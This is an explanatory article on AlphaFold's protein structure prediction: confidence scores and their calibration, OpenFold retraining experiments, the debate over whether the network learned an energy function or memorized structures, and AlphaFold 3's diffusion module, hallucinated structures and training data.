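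A low pLDDT often occurs because a stretch of the protein is disordered, meaning it has no fixed shape. An earlier study estimated that disordered stretches make up 37–50% of human residues. AlphaFold draws them as long loose ribbons. Of the residues that other software predicted to be disordered, 78% had a pLDDT below 50. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues also tested pLDDT on a standard collection of proteins with known disordered regions. A randomly chosen disordered residue had a lower pLDDT than a randomly chosen ordered one about 90% of the time, which was competitive with the best software designed to detect disorder. Nobody had trained pLDDT for this task, but it works because a stretch with no fixed shape has no predictable structure.

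A residue with a low pLDDT is not always disordered. Some stretches take a fixed shape only when they bind a partner that was missing from the input, some have too few related sequences in the alignment, and the model simply predicts others poorly. Google DeepMind (2021) advised users to treat a pLDDT below 50 only as a possible sign of disorder.

A high pLDDT does not rule out disorder either. *Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2* found confident scores for 14.3% of the roughly 3.5 million human residues that a specialised program predicted to be disordered. Many of these stretches probably fold only under certain conditions, such as when they bind another protein. AlphaFold 2 then predicts the folded shape with high confidence, even though the stretch may be disordered for much of its time in the cell.

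Google DeepMind publishes its predictions in the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* with EMBL-EBI, a European public institute for biological data. In the autumn of 2026 the database held more than 260 million predictions, about a thousand times the number of experimental structures in the PDB. Anyone may use them, including companies. The database began with single chains but now includes some complexes. In September 2026 it added over 12,000 confident predictions of paired viral proteins, and in October it began linking individual residues to publications about them. Randolph reports that Google DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team by the summer of 2026. The database and the public prediction server remain available.

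### Turning scores for complexes into probabilities

For a complex of several chains, the main question is whether the chains meet in the right way. The usual score for this is the interface predicted TM-score (ipTM). Its formula is like that of pTM, but when the program aligns the structures on a residue in one chain, it counts only the errors of residues in the other chains. ipTM was not designed as a probability, but because it runs from 0 to 1, many biologists read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the prediction is right.

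Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, measured how misleading this reading is. They judged each prediction by DockQ, which scores how closely the predicted interface matches the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction counts as acceptable from 0.23, medium from 0.49 and high quality from 0.80. Fewer predictions pass the stricter thresholds, so a single ipTM cannot be the probability of passing each threshold.

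To fix this without changing AlphaFold, they took predictions with known answers and fitted a curve from ipTM to the share that passed a given quality threshold. If 40 of 100 predictions with an ipTM near 0.8 reach high quality, the calibrated probability at 0.8 is about 0.4. A prediction with a higher ipTM may get the same probability as one with a lower ipTM, but never a lower probability.

They fitted one set of curves to AlphaFold 3 predictions for 7,045 complexes of antibodies with their targets, and tested it on 1,257 newer ones. They fitted another to general protein complexes and applied it to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database. The table gives the average gap between the stated probability and the share of predictions that passed:

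| DockQ threshold | Antibodies, ipTM as it stands | Antibodies, calibrated | Database complexes, ipTM as it stands | Database complexes, curve from other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.146 | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.116 |
| 0.49 | 0.191 | 0.014 | 0.092 | 0.163 |
| 0.80 | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.309 | 0.081 |

For high-quality antibody predictions, ipTM read as a probability was off by 33 percentage points on average, and calibration cut this error to about one point. On the database complexes, the curve fitted to other proteins made the probabilities worse at two of the three thresholds. The relation between confidence and accuracy varied with the kind of complex, so a curve that is accurate for one collection of proteins can give misleading probabilities for another.

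A modest amount of new data corrected this. Sagadinov and colleagues needed about 30 database complexes of known structure to fit a new curve that gave better probabilities than uncalibrated ipTM at the two lower thresholds, and even fewer at the strictest threshold. For antibodies, as few as 50 predictions with known answers helped, and using more than 500 to 1,000 added little.

Calibration does not change the order in which a score ranks predictions, so it cannot help where the score fails to separate right predictions from wrong ones. This is a greater problem for small molecules bound to proteins. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) tested several models that predict a protein and a bound molecule together, taking the most confident prediction for each complex. On average, a correct prediction had a higher ipTM than an incorrect one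 only about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Individual models ranged from 61% to 84%.

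## 2021 to 2024: retraining AlphaFold to find out what it learned

When DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in 2021, it released the trained weights and the code for making predictions, but not the training code or the alignments used in training. Outside researchers could run the network but could not train it on different data. They therefore could not remove some of the structures and retrain it to test directly whether it needed 100,000 structures, or whether it could predict a fold missing from its training data.

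### A copy that anyone can train

*OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) describes a reproduction of AlphaFold 2 with training code and data. OpenFold performs the same calculations as AlphaFold 2, so each program can run with the other's weights. Its training set contained about 132,000 unique chains from the PDB and predicted structures for about 270,000 other sequences. AlphaFold 2 made those predictions, whereas AlphaFold 2's own self-distillation had used predictions from an earlier copy of itself.

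The two programs were about equally accurate. Ahdritz and colleagues report a mean lDDT of 91.1 for OpenFold and 91.3 for AlphaFold 2 on nearly 200 recent structures from CAMEO, a service that continually tests predictors on new PDB entries.

Training OpenFold fully took about 50,000 GPU hours, but it reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 1,500. Ahdritz and colleagues could therefore train many networks on altered data by stopping each one early.

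Some training runs got stuck at an lDDT of 30 to 35 and, if left running for more than 10,000 steps, suddenly jumped above 80. The 10 Å limit in FAPE appears to have caused this, because slightly reducing an error above the limit does not lower the loss. AlphaFold 2's procedure applied the limit to every protein in about 90% of batches. Most atoms are far out of place early in training, so the network learned little from most batches. Ahdritz and colleagues instead applied the limit to about 90% of the proteins within each batch, so that some large errors always counted in full. All 15 runs with this change learned quickly, compared with two of five without it.

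### Training on a thousand structures

To find out how many structures the network needs, Ahdritz and colleagues drew random sets of 17,000, 10,000, 5,000, 2,500, 2,000 and 1,000 chains from the PDB and trained a new network on each for at least 7,000 steps. They left out the predicted structures, because these would have brought in information from the rest of the PDB.

A network trained on 10,000 chains, or 7.6% of the data, reached an lDDT above 81. One trained on all the data peaked at 83, after 20,000 steps. Accuracy fell gradually with smaller sets, but even the smallest, with 1,000 chains, gave an lDDT of 64. The network trained on that set learned something that applied to other proteins, even though it saw each chain about 900 times (if the batches were as large as in the main run), usually as a different crop.

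The first AlphaFold's median lDDT in the 2018 CASP round was 62. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 2's design makes it 100 times as data-efficient as its predecessor, which they say trained on over 100,000 chains. Senior and colleagues, who built the first AlphaFold, counted 29,427 domains in its training set, which would make the ratio closer to 30. Both ratios are rough because the two systems' scores also come from different test proteins.

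A thousand structures are enough only because the network also receives an alignment for every protein. Programs were already extracting contacts from alignments before 2018, some without training on any structures. OpenFold has to learn from the PDB how to turn such evidence into coordinates, which apparently takes far fewer examples than learning how sequence alone determines shape. The result is encouraging for RNA, which also shows co-variation but had only 1,664 structures in the PDB. It is little evidence that so few structures would be enough for molecules without such an evolutionary record.

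### Withholding whole kinds of structure

A random sample of 1,000 chains still contains many different folds. To test OpenFold on folds it had not seen, Ahdritz and colleagues used CATH, a database that sorts protein domains into nested groups. The broadest groups are four classes, such as mainly helices or mainly strands. These divide into 42 architectures, by how the helices and strands are arranged in space, and then into 1,385 topologies, which also depend on the order in which the chain connects them. A topology is roughly what biologists mean by a fold.

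One experiment removed from the training data every chain that contained any of 100 randomly chosen topologies, then tested the network on one chain from each topology. Further networks were trained on smaller and smaller shares of the remaining topologies. A second experiment did the same with architectures, withholding five. In a third, one network was trained on mainly helical domains and another on domains made mainly of strands, and both were tested on domains with plenty of both helices and strands. No network received templates.

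Because each experiment had its own test proteins, Ahdritz and colleagues also ran all the networks on the CAMEO set:

| Training data | Mean lDDT on CAMEO |
|---|---|
| All remaining topologies | 80.6 |
| 50% of topologies | 78.6 |
| 10% of topologies | 67.8 |
| 5% of topologies | 56.7 |
| All remaining architectures | 79.5 |
| 50% of architectures | 76.3 |
| 10% of architectures | 62.7 |
| 5% of architectures | 58.6 |
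| Mainly helices | 68.9 |
| Mainly strands | 71.3 |

The variety of the training chains mattered more than their number. A network trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random.

The CAMEO proteins include folds from the networks' training data, so the withheld proteins are a better test of new folds. On the withheld proteins, the network trained on 5% of topologies, or about 2,000 chains, scored nearly 60. A network trained on only one architecture also scored close to 60 on architectures absent from its training data. The two networks trained on a single class scored above 70 on mixed domains.

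These results show that the network can roughly predict a fold that was absent from its training data, though it may still need familiar parts. Withholding a topology removes one arrangement of helices and strands, but the same short helices, tight turns and pairs of strands recur in hundreds of other topologies. Even the training sets limited to one structural class were mixed, since mainly helical domains contain a few strands and domains made mainly of strands contain a few helices. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns mostly from these local patterns and much less from whole folds.

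One example of how far such patterns go is TMED1, a human protein with a domain made almost entirely of strands. The network trained mainly on helices failed to form the domain's sheets properly and put a small helix where none belongs, but the prediction was not a complete failure.

The lDDT score also makes these networks look better than they are, because it covers only short distances, and reducing the variety of the training data harmed the overall arrangement of the chain more than its local structure. The networks also received the natural alignments for the withheld proteins, so the experiments tested new folds in families with many known sequences. They don't show how well the network would predict a new fold with few known relatives.

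### What the network learns first

Ahdritz and colleagues also saved predictions throughout training and scored pieces of each protein as well as the whole. The model became accurate on short pieces of chain long before it did on whole proteins. At step 1,000, pieces of ten residues had an average GDT above 50, while whole proteins scored below 10. Scores for whole proteins began to rise quickly around step 1,800 and reached about 70 by step 3,000, when the short pieces scored 90. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to ten points.

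The predictions also gained their dimensions one at a time. Early ones resembled the final structure squashed onto a line, and later ones resembled it squashed onto a plane, before they became three-dimensional.

Helices and strands are local features, but DSSP, a program that identifies them in a structure, detected most of them only after the overall shape had nearly settled. It detected helices first, then sheets, then rarer forms, and most helices went from undetected to complete almost at once. DSSP identifies them by their hydrogen bonds, which requires precise atom positions, so the network may have had the rough path of a helix right well before DSSP could detect it, which would fit the order described above. The second round of training, on longer crops, continued the trend towards finer detail. It hardly raised the accuracy scores, but it removed overlapping atoms and other violations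 of chemical constraints.

The confidence score, pLDDT, was too high at first, then too low, and gradually came to match the true lDDT. It may have started too high because an untrained confidence head that gives every lDDT range the same probability reports a pLDDT of 50, far above the true lDDT of the first predictions. It may then have been too low because the structures were improving rapidly, while the head had learned mostly from older and worse ones.

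Even while its predictions were poor, the network gave higher confidence to the better ones. This shows that a network can learn to estimate its errors before it learns to predict structures accurately. It took much longer to learn to rank candidate structures that another program had produced. That ability is the basis of a debate about what AlphaFold 2 has learned.

### Ranking structures without an alignment

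Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, tested whether AlphaFold 2 could recognise a good structure without any evolutionary evidence. They used 133 proteins of known structure, each with thousands of candidate structures of varying quality, called decoys. For each decoy, they gave AlphaFold 2 the protein's sequence and the decoy as a template, but no alignment. They removed the decoy's sequence and most of its side-chain atoms from the template, because AlphaFold 2 was overconfident in a decoy whose sequence matched the protein's.

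They then scored the decoy by

score = pLDDT × pTM × TM-score between the decoy and AlphaFold 2's output.

The last factor is necessary because AlphaFold 2's confidence applies to its own output, which may differ from the decoy. Suppose pLDDT is 0.90 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and pTM is 0.85. If the output stays close to the decoy, with a TM-score of 0.98, the decoy scores 0.75. If AlphaFold 2 produces a different structure, with a TM-score of 0.40, the decoy scores 0.31.

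The table compares this method with DeepAccNet, a neural network built to estimate the accuracy of models, and with the energy function of the Rosetta program. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method put all the decoys in the right order:

| Method | Mean rank correlation with true quality | Mean TM-score of the top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, no alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
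| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta energy | 0.760 | 0.901 |

AlphaFold 2 may have trained on some of these 133 proteins, so Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test on targets from the 2020 CASP round, using the 150 best models that automatic servers had submitted for each target. AlphaFold 2 chose better models than any method entered in that round's contest for judging models.

Without an alignment or a template, AlphaFold 2 predicted the 133 proteins poorly, with an average TM-score of 0.408, even though it could recognise good structures when it was given them. Roney and Ovchinnikov propose that the network has learned something like an energy function, which for a given sequence is lowest near the true structure. By "energy" they do not mean the molecule's physical free energy. In this explanation, the alignment gives the network a starting point near the minimum, and the later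 layers only have to move towards it. This agrees with Jumper and colleagues' suggestion that the network needs the alignment mainly to find the rough structure in its early blocks.

If AlphaFold 2 fails without an alignment because it starts its search in the wrong place, a wider search should help. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested this by linking two copies of the network. One turned an arbitrary sequence into a candidate structure, and the other scored how well the target sequence fitted that structure. A program repeatedly altered the arbitrary sequence to raise the score. For 50 of 123 proteins, the search improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 over an ordinary run without an alignment. Some of the other searches got stuck on wrong structures, usually with low confidence.

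Gut and Lemmin (2024), in *Dissecting AlphaFold2's capabilities with limited sequence information*, tested the idea with damaged templates, again without alignments. When they flattened the true structure onto a plane, AlphaFold 2 restored much of the lost depth, raising the average TM-score from 0.49 to 0.86. When they flattened it onto a line, the average score after prediction was only 0.44. Random shifts of about 1 Å in each coordinate damaged mainly local detail, and AlphaFold 2 repaired much of it, raising the lDDT from 66 to 82. Gut and Lemmin take this as support for a learned energy function, but one that works best for interactions between nearby atoms.

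Most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy on proteins with good alignments probably does not depend on the function. OpenFold networks already predicted most structures well after only a few thousand training steps, but Ahdritz and colleagues report that these networks had not yet acquired the function.

### Energy or memory?

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, offer a rival explanation for at least some proteins. They argue that AlphaFold 2 stores structures from its training data in its weights and associates related sequences with them. Good rankings of decoys do not show which explanation is right, because a network that had only learned which local shapes usually go with which sequences could also give a bad decoy a low score. A bad decoy probably contains many unusual combinations of shape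 and sequence.

Ranking two real structures of the same protein is a harder test than telling a real structure from a decoy. An accurate energy function should favour the more stable structure. Chakravarty and colleagues applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to proteins that switch between two folds, and it picked the more stable fold 50% of the time, no better than chance. This is strong evidence against AlphaFold having learned an accurate physical energy function, but weaker evidence against a rough one, because both folds are at local energy minima and may differ in energy much less than a true structure and a bad decoy do.

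An accurate energy function should also cover shapes far from the finished structure, which are almost absent from the PDB, whereas a memory of finished structures need not. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, compared the intermediate structures from eight prediction programs, including AlphaFold 2, with experiments on how proteins fold. The programs captured some information about the folding pathway, but predicted it less well than a trivial method based on features such as chain length.

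Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, weakened and slightly blurred the Evoformer's weights. As the changes spread through more blocks, the contacts in the small protein ubiquitin broke in the order that folding experiments had established, whereas random changes of the same size broke the chain apart. But this agreement concerns one very well-studied protein, with an alignment cut down to make the network more sensitive.

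An explanation intermediate between memory and an accurate energy function is that AlphaFold 2's energy function has its minima in the right places but is inaccurate elsewhere. Walker, Fujimura and colleagues (2025), in *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, reach this conclusion from LC8, a small protein that binds a short stretch of many different partners. Across all the partners, AlphaFold 2's confidence scores did not track measured binding strength. Among 30 predictions with the same central motif and partner length, one score accounted for 61% of the variation in binding strength. AlphaFold 2 also predicted binding for some mutants whose mutations abolish it. An accurate energy function should have done better across all the partners, and memory alone should not have tracked binding strength at all. However, the evidence comes from a single protein,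 and Walker and colleagues weighed the explanations using likelihoods they assigned by judgment.

If the alignment determines where the search starts, a different alignment should lead the same network to a different structure. In *Synthetic sequence alignments as programmable probes of learned conformational landscapes*, Gut, Kleinschmidt and Lemmin (2026) used a design program to generate 128 sequences for each target shape. With these artificial alignments, the predictors they tested produced 150 of 174 target shapes, including some that natural alignments never produced. Most of the shapes were probably in the training data, though, so the predictors may have reproduced memorized structures. When Gut and colleagues started from shapes in molecular simulations, the predictions were biased towards compact forms common in the training data.

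The clearest way to separate the explanations is to withhold the structures from training. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used CFold, a version of the AlphaFold 2 network that other researchers had trained on a smaller part of the PDB. CFold predicted one of seven second folds missing from its training data accurately and with high confidence, while AlphaFold 2 predicts most of them. The simplest explanation is that AlphaFold 2 memorized these folds from its training data.

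CFold might instead have learned poorer general rules because it had less data. Schafer and Porter doubt this, since CFold trained on more than 50,000 structures and OpenFold did almost as well with 10,000 as with the full set. But OpenFold's result came from lDDT scores on ordinary proteins, in networks whose training stopped before they could rank decoys well, so it does not show that 10,000 or 50,000 structures are enough to learn an energy function. Schafer and Porter say that retraining AlphaFold 2 on everything except these second folds would settle the question, but they had not done so because it would take a great deal of computing power.

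## 2021 to 2024: from single proteins to complexes, and the false structures of AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2 learned from single protein chains, although many proteins work only in combination with others. Soon after its release, researchers found that simple changes to the input made it predict some complexes surprisingly well. DeepMind then trained AlphaFold-Multimer specifically on complexes and described it in *Protein complex prediction with AlphaFold-Multimer* (2021). According to *The Illustrated AlphaFold*, an online guide, the program can put the sequences of two proteins from the same species in one row of the alignment. The network can then detect residues in different proteins that vary together. On 17 pairs of proteins without templates, AlphaFold-Multimer reached at least medium quality for 13, compared with nine for the best earlier system.

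By the 2022 CASP round, CASP15, many groups had built AlphaFold-Multimer into their own programs. *The impact of AI-based modeling on the accuracy of protein assembly prediction* (2023) reports a success rate of 90% on 41 complexes, up from 31% in 2020, and attributes the rise largely to AlphaFold-Multimer. The two rounds had different targets, but easier ones could hardly explain so large a rise. In over a third of cases the groups did better than AlphaFold-Multimer alone, mainly by building better alignments, generating more candidates or assembling large complexes by hand from smaller predictions. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* reports that results remained poor for flexible complexes and for antibodies, which share no evolutionary history with the molecules they bind.

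### One network for most molecules in the PDB

AlphaFold-Multimer accepted only proteins, but proteins also bind DNA, RNA, metal ions and ligands (small molecules, including most drugs). AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind built with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the joint structure of proteins and these other molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes its design.

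AlphaFold 2 builds a structure from backbone frames and side-chain angles, which a ligand does not have. AlphaFold 3 therefore divides its input into tokens, with one for each standard amino acid, one for each nucleotide of DNA or RNA, and one for each non-hydrogen atom of anything else. A protein of 300 residues, a piece of DNA with 40 nucleotides and a drug with 30 non-hydrogen atoms make 370 tokens, so the pair representation has 370 × 370 = 136,900 cells.

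The alignment has a smaller role in AlphaFold 3 than in AlphaFold 2. The network processes it in four blocks instead of 48, then drops it. These blocks replace most of the attention with a simpler weighted average. Everything the network has learned from the alignment must by then be in the pair representation. The next 48 blocks, called the Pairformer, work on the pair representation and on one list of features per token. They keep the triangle updates of AlphaFold 2, and the program still recycles the results through the trunk. Unlike AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 is not trained to restore hidden letters in the alignment.

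This fits Jumper and colleagues' suggestion that the alignment matters mainly in the early blocks. But Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 predicts proteins with few relatives less accurately, and that its accuracy depends on the number of related sequences in much the same way as AlphaFold-Multimer's.

### Turning noise into atom positions

AlphaFold 3 replaces AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion module, which starts from random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step. Abramson and colleagues had seen that removing most of the structure module's complexity reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy only slightly, so they dropped frames and side-chain angles and designed the new module to work directly on atom coordinates.

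To train the module, the program rotates and shifts a known structure at random, then adds noise to every coordinate. It draws the noise from a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, is also random and can be a fraction of an ångström or many ångströms. The module must predict the original positions from the noisy positions, σ and the trunk's results. At low noise it learns details such as bond lengths, and at high noise it learns how whole chains and molecules lie relative to one another. Training on randomly rotated structures means the module can learn that orientation does not matter, which AlphaFold 2 had built into its invariant point attention.

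In outline, the loss is

L = λ(σ) × (L_position + α × L_bond) + L_lDDT.

L_position is a weighted average of the squared errors in atom positions, after the program has superposed the predicted and true structures. L_bond measures errors in the lengths of bonds between molecules, L_lDDT is based on a smoothed form of lDDT, and λ(σ) is a weight that depends on the noise level.

Here is one atom from an invented training example with σ = 4 Å, in a structure that needs no further superposition:

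| Quantity | Value (Å) |
|---|---|
| True position | (6.0, 0.0, 3.0) |
| Noise | (2.0, −4.8, 1.2) |
| Noisy position, which the module receives | (8.0, −4.8, 4.2) |
| Module's prediction | (6.5, −0.6, 3.2) |
| Error | (0.5, −0.6, 0.2) |

The squared error is 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.65 Å². The program averages such errors over all the atoms and changes the weights to reduce the loss.

For a new protein, the true positions are unknown, so the program starts from pure noise and applies the module repeatedly while lowering σ. In its basic form, a step from noise level σ to a lower level σ′ is

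x′ = x̂ + (σ′/σ) × (x − x̂),

where x is the atom's current position and x̂ is the module's prediction. If the atom in the table were part of a new structure and σ fell from 4 to 3 Å, it would move a quarter of the way to the prediction, from (8.0, −4.8, 4.2) to about (7.6, −3.8, 4.0). The module would then make a new prediction from there. AlphaFold 3 also adds a little fresh noise along the way, so that repeated runs give more varied structures.

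Small steps are necessary because the early predictions are averages. Suppose that, given the trunk's output, an atom is equally likely to lie at −3 Å or +3 Å along an axis. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two positions, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy position. If the noisy position is +2 Å and σ is 10 Å, both are almost equally probable and the best prediction is +0.18 Å, a position the atom never occupies. If σ is 1 Å instead, the best prediction is +3.0 Å. As the noise falls, one position goes from slightly more probable to almost certain, and a run that starts from different noise may end at −3 Å instead.

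Each finished structure therefore has sharp details even when the network's prediction of the overall arrangement is very uncertain. AlphaFold 3 does without most of the carefully tuned penalties that AlphaFold 2 needed to discourage impossible bonds.

The module takes much less computation than the trunk, so during training the program runs the trunk once per example and trains the module on 48 noisy copies of that example's structure. With 256 examples in a batch, each weight update uses 12,288 noisy structures.

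### Accuracy by type of complex

Detailed figures are available for a version of AlphaFold 3 from about half a year before its publication. They come from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Performance and structural coverage of the latest, in-development AlphaFold model* (2023). Apart from the ligand and RNA tests, the figures cover only complexes without close relatives in the training data:

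| Type of complex | Measure | Earlier program | AlphaFold, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and ligand | Ligand within 2 Å (%) | 52.3 | 73.6 |
| Protein and protein | DockQ above 0.23 (%) | 68.9 | 78.1 |
| Antibody and protein | DockQ above 0.23 (%) | 21.2 | 51.5 |
| Protein and double-stranded DNA | Interface lDDT | 28.2 | 62.9 |
| Protein and RNA | Interface lDDT | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| RNA alone | lDDT | 35.5 | 48.6 |

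The earlier programs are AutoDock Vina for ligands, AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3 for proteins and RoseTTAFold2NA for DNA and RNA. Accuracy improved much less for single protein chains, with the median lDDT rising from 87.2 to 88.4.

The ligand test, PoseBusters, contains 428 proteins, each with a bound small molecule. After superposing the binding pockets, a program measures the RMSD between the predicted and true ligands. Vina received the true structure of each protein and the region where the ligand binds, while AlphaFold received only the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula, which gave Vina an advantage. Some PoseBusters structures were older than AlphaFold 3's usual training cut-off, so for this test the developers trained a separate model on structures released by 30 September 2019. The final AlphaFold 3 reached 76%, according to EMBL-EBI's *How have AlphaFold 3’s predictions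 been validated?* Results on ligands unlike those in the training data can be much weaker than such averages.

Abramson and colleagues report that the final model did substantially better than strong specialised programs in all but one category. On RNA from the 2022 CASP round, it did not match the best group, which had help from human experts. It also had difficulty with sugars attached to proteins, placing single sugars within 2 Å in 46.1% of cases and chains of several sugars in 42.1%, although these tests included experimental structures of all qualities.

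AlphaFold 3 made a large gain on antibodies, but its best results took a lot of computation. The program normally runs with five random seeds, generates five structures from each, and keeps the structure with the highest confidence. For antibodies, the chosen structure kept improving up to 1,000 seeds. Generating one structure per seed instead of five made little difference, so the useful variety came from rerunning the whole network and not just the diffusion module. Other kinds of complex improved less with more seeds.

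Abramson and colleagues conclude that a lack of shared evolutionary history is not a substantial obstacle to predicting interactions. The gain on antibodies only partly supports this. On FoldBench, an independent test that excluded close relatives of the training data, AlphaFold 3 was the best of the models compared but still failed on more than half of the antibody complexes. Three newer open models have reached success rates of 67–76% on FoldBench's antibody interfaces, compared with 47.9% for AlphaFold 3, according to Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*.

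### Structure where there is none

The diffusion module introduced a new kind of error, which machine-learning researchers call hallucination. In disordered regions, where AlphaFold 2 produced easily recognised ribbons, early versions of AlphaFold 3 tended to produce compact structures with realistic bonds and sometimes well-formed helices.

Training on the PDB can do little to prevent these false structures. Experiments usually cannot locate the atoms of a disordered stretch, so the PDB entry omits them and there are no true positions to compare with the prediction. The network learns only from the residues that are present, mostly in helices, strands and packed loops, and probably applies the same patterns to the missing ones. AlphaFold 2's training data had the same gaps, but its structure module did not have to give every uncertain region a sharply defined structure.

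The developers corrected the error by adding predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer to the training data. Abramson and colleagues call this cross-distillation, because the teacher has a different design from the student. Combining their account with two descriptions of the method, the procedure was:

1. The developers selected PDB proteins with large gaps. Lecture slides from Princeton University (2026) give the number as 25,000, each with more than 40 unresolved residues.
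2. AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3 predicted the complete protein chains and drew most of the missing stretches as extended loops.
3. A program superposed each prediction on the experimental structure and put back the DNA, RNA and ligands, which AlphaFold-Multimer could not process. If this made atoms overlap, the program discarded the structure, so that AlphaFold 3 would not learn to accept overlaps. *The Illustrated AlphaFold* describes this step.
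4. AlphaFold 3 trained on the completed structures along with its other examples. It now had target positions for the disordered residues, and the loss rose when it predicted a compact structure in place of a loop.

In the first stage of training, the developers used these examples only for the loss on protein chains, and they included the other molecules from the second stage on. They also changed how the program ranks finished structures, adding a term that favours those with more surface exposed to water, such as structures with extended loops.

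The ribbons are not accurate either, because a disordered stretch of protein moves between many shapes and no single drawing can be right. AlphaFold 3 mainly learned a convention for drawing regions it cannot predict, from an older model that is less accurate overall. Filtering out all low-confidence predictions would have removed the examples it needed to learn this convention.

Abramson and colleagues report that the added structures greatly reduced the problem. They used CAID 2, a standard collection of proteins with known disordered regions, to compare AlphaFold 3 with a version trained without the added structures. AlphaFold 3 still predicts some false structures. For example, the structure of one nuclear pore complex, part of the channel into a cell's nucleus, has 1,854 unresolved residues, and AlphaFold 3 predicts some ordered structure among them. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles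 with* calls such cases quite rare. The network usually gives these regions a pLDDT well below 50, and this low score is the main warning when the ribbon shape is absent.

Later tests suggest the repair works better for single chains than for complexes. *AlphaFold3 and Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* finds the model reliable at predicting disorder in single chains but unpredictable in complexes. Repeated runs gave the same structure whether it was right or wrong, so getting the same helix again is little evidence that the helix exists.

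### Several teachers

Predictions of disordered proteins were a small part of the training data. AlphaFold 3 also learned from tens of millions of AlphaFold 2 predictions and from the output of an earlier copy of itself. *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2* takes the following figures from the paper's supplement:

| Training set | Source of the structures | Number | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | Experiment | About 150,000 | 0.50 |
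| Single proteins over 200 residues | AlphaFold 2 | About 13 million | 0.495 |
| Single proteins of 4–200 residues | AlphaFold 2 | About 28 million | 0.005 |
| Proteins with disordered regions | AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3 | 14,000–25,000 | 0.02 |
| RNA | AlphaFold 3 | About 65,000 | 0.05 |
| DNA with proteins that bind it | AlphaFold 3 | 16,439 | 0.021 |
| DNA with randomly chosen proteins | Assembled for training | Not given | 0.011 |

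The weights add up to about 1.1, so they give the relative rate at which the program draws from each set. Training used the two sets with DNA and proteins only in the later stages. In the first stage, a little under half of the examples were experimental structures and about 2% were predictions of disordered proteins, or around five in each batch of 256.

The weights also gave experimental structures far more influence than their number alone would have. An average structure from the PDB was almost 90 times as likely to be drawn as one of the longer AlphaFold 2 predictions, and a longer prediction was about 200 times as likely to be drawn as a shorter one.

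The sets made with AlphaFold 3 itself are self-distillation and cover molecules for which AlphaFold 2 could not supply training structures. For RNA, the developers kept only structures with an average predicted distance error below 2 Å. The proteins in the sixth set are transcription factors, which bind DNA to control genes, and laboratory experiments had already established which DNA sequences they prefer. These predictions added some new experimental information because the pairings, though not the structures, came from experiments. In the last set, the program placed a protein and a piece of DNA apart from each other, presumably so that the network would not learn that every protein binds all DNA.

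Training began with crops of 384 tokens. In this stage, the network reached 97% of its best score for structure within chains in the first 20,000 steps, but it needed 60,000 steps to reach 97% for contacts between proteins. Later stages used crops of 640 and 768 tokens, which improved every measure, especially for contacts between proteins.

Some abilities peaked early in training and then declined while others were still improving. Abramson and colleagues think the network was overfitting to the few examples available for the abilities that declined. They changed how often the program drew from each training set, and chose the final weights using an average of many scores. The developers were learning from the model's errors on a test set that the training program never used to calculate a loss.

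### Where the confidence scores come from

Predicted structures can teach AlphaFold 3 where to place atoms, but they cannot show it how large its errors are. Suppose AlphaFold 2 put a loop 10 Å from its true position, and AlphaFold 3 reproduces the mistake to within 1 Å. Measured against the teacher's structure, the error is only 1 Å, and a confidence head trained on that number would learn to be confident in a false loop. As *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2* reports, the program therefore calculates the confidence losses only on PDB structures, while all the training sets contribute to the losses on structure:

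L = 4 × L_diffusion + 0.03 × L_distogram + 0.0001 × L_confidence (PDB only).

AlphaFold 2 produced complete structures during training, so its confidence head could learn from them. In ordinary training, AlphaFold 3's diffusion module performs only single denoising steps, each starting from a noisy version of the true structure. The errors in such a step would be a poor guide to the errors in a structure generated from pure noise.

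During training, the program does a short sampling run, called a mini-rollout, to give the confidence heads realistic errors to learn from. It generates a complete structure from noise, taking larger steps than usual to save computation, and then compares this structure with the experimental one.

Before measuring the error, the program has to decide which parts of the prediction correspond to which parts of the PDB entry. In a complex of two identical chains, the network may put chain A where the entry has chain B. The prediction is equally good, but comparing A with A would give a large error. The program therefore swaps identical chains, and equivalent atoms within ligands, to find the best match.

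The training procedure uses the matched structures to calculate the lDDT of each atom, the aligned error for each pair of tokens, and the error in the distance between them. The confidence heads learn to predict these values. Another head estimates whether an experiment would locate each atom. According to *The Illustrated AlphaFold*, these losses change only the weights of the confidence heads, so they do not make the structures more accurate. The developers trained the head for aligned error in a final stage, after training on structure had ended.

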